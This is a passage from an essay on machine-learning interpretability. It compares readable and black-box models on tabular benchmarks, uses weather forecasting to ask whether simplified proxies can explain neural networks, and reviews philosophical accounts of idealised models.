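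The organisers' benchmark was a regression on four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was usually the same outcome at age nine. The best entries predicted only slightly better, accounting for about 20 per cent of the variation in hardship and grades and about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. The four-variable model came close to the more complex ones because no model predicted well, so the small difference does not make it good enough to guide decisions about a family.

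### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons cover many more datasets and are less favourable to simple models. Several include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model with one curve per variable and a few terms for pairs of variables. They usually compare it with boosted trees, built with programs such as XGBoost, which add up the predictions of hundreds of small trees.

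In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) tested a new readable method on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. The method used 14 to 28 times fewer components than boosted trees and came within 1.4 percentage points of them, on average, in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) scored slightly higher than the new method but needed much larger tables of values. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), which included a collection of regression problems (predicting a quantity), an EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost on those problems but behind TabPFN, a tabular foundation model.

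Tabular foundation models are large networks, most of which learn from vast numbers of artificial tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training. They now lead the rankings on *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. It rates methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means about ten expected wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 99 entries on this benchmark. The top 37, rated from 1,957 down to 1,340, include no linear model and no EBM.

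They also report a second benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets. The "possible cut in error" below is the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if the best method for each dataset were used instead. Every entry except the foundation model is a tuned combination of several versions of one method.

| Method | Elo, classification | Possible cut in error | Elo, regression | Possible cut in error |
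|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,405 | 10% | 1,498 | 4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,169 | 21% | 1,182 | 9% |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 962 | 28% | 924 | 14% |
| Linear model | 949 | 31% | 793 | 24% |

These ratings imply that the foundation model should beat the linear one on about 93 per cent of classification datasets and 98 per cent of regression datasets. The margins may still be small in absolute terms. If error means the shortfall from a perfect AUC, cutting it by 31 per cent would raise an AUC from 0.90 to 0.93. In classification, the linear model performed about as well as the random forest, which few people would call readable. Rudin considers linear models too simple for most problems, so an EBM would be a fairer test, but this benchmark does not list one.

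The gap between simple and complex models also varies widely between datasets, which averages don't show. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores for seven datasets on a scale from 0 to 1. On one, logistic regression, a linear model for yes/no outcomes, scored 0.701 and XGBoost scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. A single decision tree scored 0.932 on that dataset, so most of the gap came from choosing the wrong simple model. On a third, XGBoost scored 0.638, a decision tree 0.448, and logistic regression lower still.

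Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. In regression, EBMs and short formulas found by computer search clearly beat linear models. In classification, most of the methods overlapped too much to rank.

So a well-chosen readable model often comes close to boosted trees, which were the usual black box for tabular data when Rudin first made her case. The foundation models have probably widened the gap between readable models and the best black boxes. Rudin said in 2025 that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. That now looks doubtful for tabular data in general, although these rankings don't separate noisy datasets from clean ones.

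### The price of interpretability

People choosing between a simple model and a more complex one need to know how much accuracy they would give up for a given gain in simplicity. In *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues propose a way to measure this. They treat reading a model as a series of small steps from an empty starting point, such as adding one term to a formula or splitting one leaf of a tree. In the basic version, a model's complexity is the smallest number of steps needed to reach it. The analyst finds the most accurate model for each number of steps, then compares them to see how much accuracy each simplification loses.

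One of the paper's examples predicts a child's age from height and weight, which are standardised and closely correlated. The best formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. With no terms, the error is 2.04. These figures imply that the best formula with height alone has an error of about 0.42. Dropping weight raises the error by 0.17, and dropping height as well raises it by another 1.62, so a reader who wants a shorter formula should keep height.

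How much accuracy is given up to make a model readable depends on what counts as a step, and counting steps misses part of what makes a model readable. Someone who reads the full formula from the left starts with 2.12 × height, which on its own has an error of 1.13. Someone who starts with −0.94 × weight has an error of 4.74, which is worse than using no formula, because heavier children tend to be older. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also define measures that favour models whose early steps are fairly accurate.

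The λ in Rudin's formula is the most accuracy an analyst is willing to lose to remove one rule. Cutting the lender's policy from nine conditions to seven lowers accuracy by about 14 percentage points if repayment follows the policy exactly, but by only about 5.5 if 30 per cent of outcomes are reversed at random.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Estimates of how much accuracy is lost by using simple rules assume that accuracy on past records is the right measure. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

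Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the rule to send them home would have taken away the treatment that lowered their death rate. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned, so the researchers decided against using it on patients.

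In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his colleagues fitted an additive model to records of about 14,000 patients. It was about as accurate as a random forest. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but this time the effect appeared as a separate term that doctors could see and delete.

A test on held-back patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care and the rule would have improved the score. A readable model can therefore be safer than an equally accurate black box, but only if the reader knows enough to recognize a bad rule. Doctors might have missed a less obvious error.

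### What an equally accurate rule leaves unexplained

A simple rule that predicts loan repayment as well as a bank's neural network describes the lending problem rather than the network. Two models that are each right 70 per cent of the time can disagree on up to 60 per cent of cases, because their mistakes may fall on entirely different cases. The rule therefore cannot show an applicant why the network refused them.

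Rudin proposes replacing the network. She suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least require companies to report how accurate readable models are. If the bank keeps its network, the network still needs to be explained. If the bank replaces it, someone must choose among models that are equally accurate but treat some applicants differently. Rudin considers this freedom useful because experts can pick a model that makes sense to them, but their choice also affects whether those applicants get a loan.

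There is little evidence for this view outside tabular data. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language, and attributes this to a lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is almost always a right answer for a complex model to find. In Go, too, the rules determine which side wins with perfect play. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from training examples, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and add up the similarities. These have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But the comparison still relies on a large network, so a person can follow only the last step.

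Noise also cannot fully explain why simple rules often work as well as complex models. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, which is often uncertain, yet no short rule comes close to a large network at this task. The Rashomon argument depends on simple models that can approximate the good complex ones, and nobody has found any for language. Predicting text also draws on many separate facts, such as Lillicrap and Kording's fact about balloons.

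## The argument from weather prediction

Rudin's proposal to replace the network with a readable model is not yet an option for language or for most work with images. People who want to understand the networks that do this work need a simplified account of the network itself, and sceptics doubt that such an account could be worth much. Weather forecasting looks like a counterexample, because forecasters use simplified models successfully although nobody understands the atmosphere in every detail. The argument runs as follows:

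1. Nobody can describe the atmosphere in full.
2. Simplified models of the atmosphere still predict the weather and explain it.
3. So the lack of a full understanding of a system does not rule out a useful simplified model of it.
4. Trained networks resemble the atmosphere in the relevant way, since both consist of a vast number of interacting parts.
5. So the complexity of a trained network does not rule out a useful simplified model of it either.

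Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who study networks, compare their work to that of a physicist who observes the weather and wants to understand, predict and possibly steer it. How much the argument proves depends on what simplified weather models are like and why they work.

### Seven variables and a failed forecast

The atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules. At the start of the twentieth century, the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed ignoring the individual molecules and describing the air at each place by seven quantities: pressure, temperature, density, humidity, and wind speed in three directions. This is *coarse-graining*, which replaces many small-scale details with a few large-scale quantities. Physicists already had seven equations for these seven quantities, so anyone who knew the value of each quantity everywhere at one moment could in principle calculate the values for the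 next.

Nobody can solve these equations exactly. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, tried to solve them approximately by hand, for a day that had already passed. According to Weinberger, in *Everyday Chaos*, the arithmetic took six weeks. In results published in 1922, Richardson calculated that the pressure at a place in Germany would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, but it had hardly changed. The average pressure at sea level is 1,013 hPa, so the rise he calculated would have added a seventh to the weight of the air overhead.

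Richardson's equations were sound, but his measured winds and pressures did not quite balance each other. In the full equations, a small imbalance sets off fast waves that swamp the slower changes in the weather. Decades later, the meteorologist Peter Lynch repeated the calculation with starting data smoothed to remove the imbalance, and the pressure changed by only about 1 hPa. Richardson's forecast failed because his model included fast waves that hardly matter for tomorrow's weather.

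### A rule for the wind

The balance missing from Richardson's data follows a short rule. Pressure pushes air from high to low, but the Earth's rotation deflects moving air, to the right in the northern hemisphere, and deflects it more strongly the faster it moves. The air speeds up and turns until the two effects cancel. It then blows along the lines of equal pressure on a weather map, at a speed that depends on how closely the lines are spaced:

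speed = (pressure difference ÷ distance) ÷ (air density × f)

Here f measures the strength of the deflection. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives it as 2Ω sin(latitude), where Ω is the Earth's rate of rotation, 0.0000729 radians per second. At a latitude of 45 degrees, f is about 0.000103. If the pressure changes by 1 hPa (100 pascals) over 100 kilometres, and a cubic metre of air weighs 1.2 kilograms, the speed is

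0.001 ÷ (1.2 × 0.000103) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 29 kilometres an hour. Lines twice as close together mean twice the wind. A person can learn this rule in a few minutes and use it to read a weather map.

The rule works well for large weather systems outside the tropics. Towards the equator f shrinks to zero, so for the same spacing of the lines the rule gives wind speeds of 17 metres per second at 20 degrees, 66 at 5 degrees and infinity at the equator. Near the ground, friction slows the wind and turns it towards low pressure. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting with latent-space constraints* (2025) also lists curved flow, heating and air that is still speeding up or slowing down as causes of departure from the rule.

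The rule fails badly in hurricanes because the air follows a curved path. If the pressure changes by 50 hPa over 100 kilometres in a hurricane at 20 degrees latitude, the rule predicts a wind of 835 metres per second, more than twice the speed of sound. In fact, most of the pressure force goes into keeping the air on its curved path around the centre. Accounting for this gives a wind of about 44 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, which is typical of a real hurricane.

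So the rule fails in the storms that people most need to know about. But meteorologists can predict where it will fail, because they can tell from the physics behind the rule what it leaves out. Someone with a short rule for a neural network usually has no such theory, and discovers the exceptions only when the rule fails.

The wind rule also connects the wind and the pressure only at a single moment, so it doesn't predict what either will be tomorrow.

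### Charney's single layer, Lorenz's three equations

Jule Charney and colleagues turned the rule into part of a forecasting model in 1950. They treated the atmosphere as a single layer of air, without heating, moisture or friction, in which the wind always obeys the rule. These are *idealisations*, deliberate falsehoods that make a model manageable. (The next section asks whether a model known to be false can give understanding.) Because the pressure map now fixed the wind, the fast waves that had spoiled Richardson's forecast could not arise, and one equation was enough:

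ζ + f stays constant as the air moves.

ζ (zeta) is the spin of the air relative to the ground, and f, the same quantity as in the wind rule, is the spin that the air has because the Earth turns beneath it. In the northern hemisphere, f is 19 per cent larger at 50 degrees than at 40. Air that flows north must therefore lose spin relative to the ground, which bends its path clockwise until it heads south again. The equation thus helps to explain the huge waves in the winds several kilometres up.

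Charney's team ran the model on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, with a few hundred grid points about 700 kilometres apart. A forecast for the next day took about 24 hours to compute. The results resembled the real large-scale flow, but the model could not show a new storm drawing its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, because it contained no such contrast.

As computers improved, forecasters went back to equations closer to Bjerknes's. Their models divide the atmosphere into cells and store one average value for each quantity in each cell. *Can artificial intelligence help predict the weather?* (Thomas, 2023) gives the smallest cell size in forecasts by the American agency NOAA as about 5 kilometres.

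The averages alone do not determine what happens next. If the relative humidity is 100 per cent in half of a cell and 60 per cent in the other half, clouds form in the damp half, yet the cell's average of 80 per cent suggests a clear sky. Modellers therefore add formulas that estimate the effect of clouds from the averages. According to Thomas, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used a simplified treatment of clouds because a version that included their three-dimensional shapes took four times as long to run. Its researchers then trained a neural network to predict the difference between the two versions, and it captured the missing effect fairly well while adding almost no computing time. That network is a proxy, and the researchers could measure its fidelity because they had the slower version to compare it with.

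In 1963 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz went much further in the other direction. He reduced the motion of a layer of fluid heated from below to three equations:

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the speed at which the fluid turns over, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z is how far the temperature profile departs from a straight line. The left-hand sides are rates of change. Two starting points that differ very slightly soon lead to completely different behaviour, which mathematicians call chaos. On average, a small error grows tenfold in about 2.5 units of the model's time. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely therefore extends the useful forecast by about 2.5 units, and measuring it a hundred times more precisely extends it by only about 5.

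### Useful models that nobody could memorise

Simplified models, taken together, both predict and explain the weather, but hardly any single model does both well. The models that forecast rain are enormous. Lorenz's equations are short and help to explain why detailed forecasts become useless after a couple of weeks, but nobody could use them to forecast rain.

A global grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, coarser than the best current models use, has about a million points. Storing five quantities at 13 heights above each point, and four more at the surface, takes about 72 million numbers. That is far fewer than a description of 10⁴⁴ molecules would need, but a person writing one number per second would still take more than two years to record a single moment of weather, before calculating how it changes. Thomas reports that ECMWF's standard forecasts generated about 100 terabytes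 of data a day.

Weather prediction is therefore good evidence that a simplified model can be useful, but not that a rule short enough to remember can be. A large proxy program might help a regulator predict what a bank's lending model will do, but it would not give a refused applicant a reason they could follow.

People also knew how forces move air, and how air pressure depends on temperature and density, long before anyone tried to calculate tomorrow's weather. The laws of a neural network are just as well known at the lowest level, where they are simple arithmetic, but nobody has comparable laws for its larger parts.

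A model can sometimes be useful without such laws. Weinberger describes a scale model of the Mississippi basin that the US Army Corps of Engineers began in 1943. It covered 200 acres, and people credit it with preventing $65 million of flood damage in Omaha in 1952. Its builders didn't need a theory of the whole river, because real water flowed through the model and obeyed the same physics. The closest equivalent for a large network may be a smaller network trained on the same data. It could help predict the large network's behavior but be almost as hard to understand.

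Forecasters also find out quickly whether they were right, because each day's weather tests the previous forecasts. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes a shared archive that researchers have used for 20 years to compare the results of different weather centres. People who build proxies for networks are better off in one respect, since they can run the network on a million inputs in an afternoon and see how often the proxy agrees. But they have to choose the inputs, and they can easily leave out the rare loan application on which the proxy fails. Forecasts are tested on the weather that actually occurs, so storms appear in the tests as often as people will meet them.

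Rare extremes remain hard to predict, even with daily checks. Because weather is chaotic, weather centres run an "ensemble", a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and use the spread of results to estimate probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, examined ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts for temperatures over land in 2022. In forecasts made three days ahead, temperatures in the top tenth for the place and season occurred 14 per cent more often than the ensemble implied, and record temperatures occurred 48 per cent more often. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than all 50 forecasts, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made.

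They also tested a standard correction, a short formula for each place that adjusts the ensemble's average and spread based on past errors. It cut the share of records hotter than every forecast to between 9 and 16 per cent. But it overcorrected, and records occurred only 72 per cent as often as the corrected forecasts implied. The correction helped with ordinary days but still went wrong at the extremes, much as the sceptics would expect of a short rule meant to describe a network.

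### Molecules and neurons

The weather example shows only that complexity does not always rule out a useful simplified model. One example is enough to show this, even if networks do not resemble the atmosphere. Few sceptics would object, since Lillicrap and Kording also accept that a partial model can be useful. The resemblance matters for the stronger conclusion that a useful simplified model of a particular network probably exists.

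Critics of neuron-by-neuron explanation also compare neural networks to the weather. In their essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott note that meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. They cite the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to look for general rules at the level where the most regularities appear, and so prefer to study patterns across many neurons. The weather comparison is therefore used to argue both that simplified models may work and that studying individual neurons is the wrong way to find them. These positions are compatible, but both assume that networks have some equivalent of pressure and temperature.

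Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules for reasons that may not apply to learned models. A cubic centimetre of air near the ground holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, so chance variations in their number are about one part in five billion, and the average is practically exact. Collisions transfer energy and momentum between molecules without changing the totals, so the totals change slowly and follow laws of their own, which physicists can derive from the behaviour of molecules. Molecules of the same kind are also interchangeable, so swapping two nitrogen molecules would not change the weather. But swapping two weights in a trained network usually changes what it computes, because training has given each weight its own value.

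The imaginary lender from the first section shows that a network may still have a quantity of this kind. Its decision depends only on how many of the nine conditions an applicant meets, so the count replaces 512 combinations of answers with ten possible values, and nothing is lost. Which conditions an applicant meets matters as little as which molecules carry the energy. But suppose the lender had approved half of the 512 combinations at random. A network could learn that list just as well, and no count or average would summarise it. Both networks could have the same number of neurons, so size and complexity do not settle whether a network resembles the atmosphere. (A later section looks at the evidence from real networks.)

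In other ways, networks are much easier to study than the atmosphere, because researchers can inspect, rerun and alter any part of them. Meteorologists can rerun yesterday's weather with slightly warmer air over Iceland only in a model. If a network has large-scale quantities, these advantages make them easier to find and test.

### Forecasts that come from networks

The argument contrasts a successful science of the weather with neural networks that nobody understands. That contrast is less clear now that some of the best weather forecasts come from neural networks.

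Thomas reports that in September 2022 Peter Dueben of ECMWF told a workshop the centre would not replace its physics-based model soon. In November 2026 he explained in an interview, *Meteo, l'intelligenza artificiale sta riscrivendo la meteorologia* (Ruggieri, 2026), how learned models had caught up with physics-based ones and overtaken them at medium range (up to about two weeks ahead).

GraphCast, a well-known learned model, has 36.7 million adjustable numbers. Google DeepMind trained it on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather and did not write equations of motion into it. It takes in the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and returns the state six hours later. Feeding each result back in extends the forecast to several days.

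A newer Google system makes a forecast every hour for up to 15 days ahead. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that it set a new standard for probabilistic medium-range forecasts, and that a predecessor did the same for tropical cyclone forecasts in the 2025 hurricane season. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), the forecasts now appear in its search engine and maps.

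Most learned systems still depend on physics-based models for their starting point. Weather stations and satellites leave gaps, so forecasters combine the observations with a recent physics-based forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. This dependence may not last, since ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a learned system that forecasts directly from the observations.

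Learned models at first had trouble with extremes. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, a 2023 case study of Storm Ciarán, found that learned forecasts had weaker peak winds than physics-based ones. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues likewise found that learned models underestimated record heat. Wessel and colleagues attribute much of that result to the kind of forecast Zhang's team tested. A network trained to minimise its average squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 30 and 40 degrees are equally likely, it will predict 35, so it will rarely predict a record.

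Wessel's team therefore tested two learned models that produce ensembles. Depending on the model and how far ahead the forecasts were made, 9 to 21 per cent of record temperatures were hotter than every forecast, compared with 39 to 45 per cent for the physics-based ensemble. The learned models' advantage was smaller when the team used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 50 to 52 per cent of records were above every forecast, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble. The study covers only temperature in a single year, so it doesn't show how learned models handle extreme rain, for example. It also shows how hard rare events are to check. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained about 623,000 and 796,000 record temperatures, counted by place and time, but only 317,000 appeared in both.

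Simplified models that people built from physical laws still predict the weather well, but the most accurate forecasts now often come from neural networks whose workings are largely unknown.

These networks are also useful test cases because researchers know many of the laws that govern the weather and can check whether a network follows them. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) checked Pangu-Weather, a learned model from the Chinese company Huawei, against the wind rule. They added an artificial area of low pressure about 5 kilometres up, without the winds that should accompany it. After an hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours the wind had reached 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise, and after six it blew almost along the lines of equal pressure. When they repeated the experiment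 at the equator, where f is zero, the wind turned more slowly. The network's training data had not included a situation like this, so it had probably learned something close to the rule itself.

A learned model can still drift from the rule. In forecasts of Storm Poly, *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model to capture physical balances* (2026) found that a learned model departed from the rule by unrealistically large amounts. A physics-based model's departures stayed small and stable because its equations constrain every forecast, no matter how far ahead.

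Learned models are less reliable when conditions change in ways that their training data do not cover. In *AI and climate modeling update* (2026), climate scientist Gavin Schmidt reports that when researchers raise the temperature of all the oceans at once, learned models respond very differently from one another, and mostly unreliably. He explains that these models learn correlations, and that their predictions depend on those correlations persisting. Because the atmosphere usually changes little from one step to the next, a learned model may predict little change where a physics-based one would predict warming. This doesn't contradict the experiment with Pangu-Weather. Winds adjust to pressure all the time in the training data, though never from such an artificial start, whereas the oceans never suddenly warm all over the world.

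Researchers have also begun to look inside these networks for the large-scale objects that meteorologists use. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to GraphCast. This method rewrites the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few recurring patterns. One pattern appeared where there were tropical cyclones, and strengthening or weakening it made the predicted storm stronger or weaker. The pattern scored 0.48 as a cyclone detector, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

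The low score for single neurons fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that meaning lies in patterns across many neurons. But they also list sparse autoencoders among the methods that have disappointed, and here one found a pattern corresponding to cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette could pick out this pattern from thousands of others because volunteers had already marked the cyclones on years of weather maps. People studying other networks often lack such labels.

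## Whether a model known to be false can give understanding

Meteorologists know that the wind rule fails in hurricanes and at the equator, but they still use it to understand why the wind follows the lines on a weather map. GraphCast predicts the weather far better than any rule a person could remember, but someone who reads only its forecasts doesn't learn why the wind blows that way. People who think a simplified proxy is good enough for science therefore need to explain what scientists want from a model besides correct predictions.

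### Chomsky, Norvig and two kinds of success

At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky complained that researchers who apply statistics to language had adopted a new notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". In *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012), an interview for *The Atlantic*, he imagines closing the physics department and feeding a huge computer endless video of what happens outside the window. Chomsky grants that the computer would predict what happens next better than physicists ever will, but he thinks nobody would gain the kind of understanding that scientists have looked for since Galileo.

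Chomsky's other example is the weather. A forecaster could start from yesterday's weather in Cleveland, add a few other correlations, keep correcting the estimates and get a pretty good forecast. "That's not what meteorologists do", Chomsky says, because "they want to understand how it's working". So he counts meteorology as real science and objects only to forecasting from correlations alone.

The success of learned weather models supports Chomsky's guess that statistics can predict better than physics, but it doesn't show that prediction is the same as understanding. Hakim and Masanam were only able to check whether Pangu-Weather had learned the wind rule because people had already worked it out.

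Chomsky doesn't object to false models. He defends Galileo for studying balls that roll down frictionless planes, which don't exist, and says a biologist who studies digestion should ignore stomach flu at first. He thinks scientists should find the principles first, then add other influences if they want a closer approximation. He would not be impressed by a proxy that has high fidelity but doesn't reveal any principles.

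Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He accepts that nobody can understand a model by inspecting billions of numbers one at a time, but thinks people can learn from where it succeeds and fails. He also questions whether language has simple principles to find. Chomsky had proposed that languages differ in a small number of settings, one of which determines whether speakers drop pronouns. Spanish speakers say "tengo hambre" (literally "have hunger"), while English speakers say "I'm hungry". But English speakers drop pronouns too, as in "hope to see you soon". Norvig thinks that when the facts are this messy, nobody should prefer a simple model to an accurate one.

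Norvig also tested the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of English. "I before E" alone is right about 79 per cent of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75 per cent, because words like "science" and "species" outnumber words like "receive" by almost three to one. Norvig says a table of four-letter sequences could be ten times as accurate but would give no concise insight into spelling. Such insight would require a model of sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from. He too distinguishes accuracy from insight, and his example shows that a short rule can lack both.

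Norvig's handshake example helps to show that insight lets people answer questions about cases nobody has listed. If each of n judges shakes hands with every other judge, there are n(n − 1)/2 handshakes, or 36 for the nine judges of the US Supreme Court. A table with an entry for every number of judges from 0 to 9 gives the same answers. But if Congress added a tenth judge, the formula would give 45 and the table would have no entry.

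### Breiman's two cultures and Held's gap

Norvig connects the dispute to a 2001 paper in which Leo Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Breiman estimated that about 98 per cent of them assumed a fairly simple process had produced their data, and used the data to fit the parameters of that process. The rest used whatever algorithm predicted well, and did not expect it to resemble the process in nature.

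Breiman complained that the first culture's conclusions are about the model and may be wrong about nature. Norvig recalls hearing the leader of the Viking missions to Mars say that his job was to land on the geologists' model of Mars. People who interpret a proxy are in a similar position. The terms in a weighted sum describe that sum, and a reader can learn about the network from them only as far as the sum matches the network.

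Models built from known physics can also become hard to understand as modellers add processes to make them realistic. In 2005 the climate scientist Isaac Held described the resulting gap between simulating the climate and understanding it. He recommended studying a hierarchy of models, from very simple to fully detailed, much as biologists study bacteria, fruit flies and mice as well as people. Researchers can then see what changes at each step. A single proxy for a large network has no intermediate steps, so its users can't tell which of the proxy's features would survive if they added detail.

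### How the ideal gas law can be false and still explain

The standard example of a useful falsehood is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature and R is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both errors:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V²

The number b accounts for the space the molecules take up, and a for their attraction to each other. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C, the ideal law gives a pressure only 0.4 per cent higher than the corrected equation does in a 25-litre container, but 25 per cent higher in a half-litre container.

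The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls a model "true enough" if its falsehoods don't matter for the purpose at hand. An error of 0.4 per cent rarely matters. But someone who used the ideal gas law to calculate the amount of gas in the half-litre container from its pressure would get an answer a fifth too low. Elgin's account explains why the same law can be acceptable in one case and not the other, but someone still has to find out how large the error is.

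Michael Strevens holds that idealisations mark what makes no difference. By setting the attraction between molecules to zero, physicists signal that it hardly affects the result. Sullivan notes in *SIDEs* (2024) that they can check this with the virial equation, which adds a series of increasingly detailed corrections to the gas law. The corrections almost vanish at low pressure and high temperature. In the half-litre container they are too large to ignore, so the idealisation fails Strevens's test there.

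Angela Potochnik is more permissive. She thinks scientists look for causal patterns, limited regularities with exceptions, and may ignore real causes to make a pattern visible. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) retells her example of vampire bats, which must feed every night. A bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. Biologists explain this with a repeated game between two players, in which sharing benefits a player in the long run if the other returns the favour. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Chance and sexual reproduction do affect how bats evolve, but including them would hide the benefit of returning favours. By this standard, the gas law still helps in the half-litre container. Attraction changes the numbers there, but the gas still exerts more pressure when compressed or heated.

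Robert Batterman and Collin Rice asked in 2014 why such crude models work for very different systems. Helium and carbon dioxide have different molecules, yet both follow the gas law closely at low density. Batterman and Rice argue that a "minimal model" explains a system's behavior when someone can show why the details it omits are irrelevant, and that resemblance to the real system is not enough. For gases, all the effects specific to one kind of molecule appear in the virial corrections to the gas law, and these corrections approach zero as the density falls.

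For the lender's policy, simple arithmetic similarly shows that small differences between the nine weights don't change any decision. Researchers seldom have such a demonstration for a large trained network.

Some philosophers reply that the false part of an idealisation is merely convenient. Without assuming that the attraction between molecules is zero, the virial equation shows that it hardly matters in a thin gas, so the understanding comes from the truth that the effect is tiny. If they are right, a proxy can still help people understand a network, but only through the parts it gets right, and its users need to know which parts those are.

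### Fleisher's case for proxies

Fleisher uses these accounts to defend explanations by proxy against what he calls the rationalisation objection. In its strongest form, he thinks, it runs as follows:

1. A proxy computes a different function from the network it is supposed to explain.
2. It sometimes gives different answers from the network.
3. A model with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.
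4. So proxies probably don't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, since idealised scientific models have both faults and still give understanding. He then argues that proxies resemble these models in three ways. His main example is LIME, a program that makes small changes to a case, records the network's answers and fits a weighted sum to them. (A later section covers the method and its record.)

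The weighted sum is simple enough to calculate by hand. It gives unimportant features a weight of zero, which marks them as making no difference, as in Strevens's account. With photographs, LIME can grey out the parts that hardly affected the answer. If it greys out the animal and leaves the background, developers can see that the network is not using the animal to classify the picture. LIME also focuses on small changes, much as Potochnik's models focus on one pattern. Fleisher argues that it is more useful for a loan applicant to learn that a slightly higher income would help than to learn what an enormous change in their debts would do.

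The third step is only that such a model *probably* provides little understanding, so the gas law alone doesn't refute it. Fleisher therefore needs proxies to resemble successful idealisations in general. He accepts that successful uses may be rare for now, and that simplicity proves little, since a mistaken model can be simple too. He shows that being false does not alone disqualify a proxy.

The comparison with physics is weakest where the proxy gives a condition zero weight. Physicists know that molecules do affect one another, so they recognize a model that says otherwise as a deliberate simplification. A zero in a proxy is not obviously false, because a lender really might ignore an applicant's savings. Suppose an applicant meets all nine of the imaginary lender's conditions. No single change would affect the decision, so a weighted sum fitted to single changes gives every condition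 a weight of zero. Those weights are correct for single changes, but the applicant could easily conclude that the lender ignores jobs and missed payments altogether.

### Sullivan's test for deceptive idealisations

Sullivan agrees that falsehood is not itself the problem, and tries to say what separates a successful idealisation from a deceptive one. She compares the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the health institute RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This distorted the comparison people wanted to make between roads and farms by putting too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption.

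Sullivan therefore starts with the purpose of an explanation. An applicant may want to know why the bank refused a loan, or how to get one next time. If race had the largest effect on the decision, advice to pay off debts might be useful and still hide the reason. Sullivan accepts such advice if the applicant knows that it doesn't describe how the model decided. Good advice also depends on facts outside the model. For example, a person who finds a job will probably have more savings too, so a proxy that treats employment and savings as independent could give unrealistic advice.

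The second step is to choose a kind of idealisation that suits the purpose and to justify the choice. The third is to turn its ideals into a test. Following Strevens, Sullivan considers these rules:

- Matching: the proxy gives the same output as the original model for every input.
- Elimination: removing any of the features that the proxy treats as irrelevant leaves the original model's decision unchanged.
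- Probability: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

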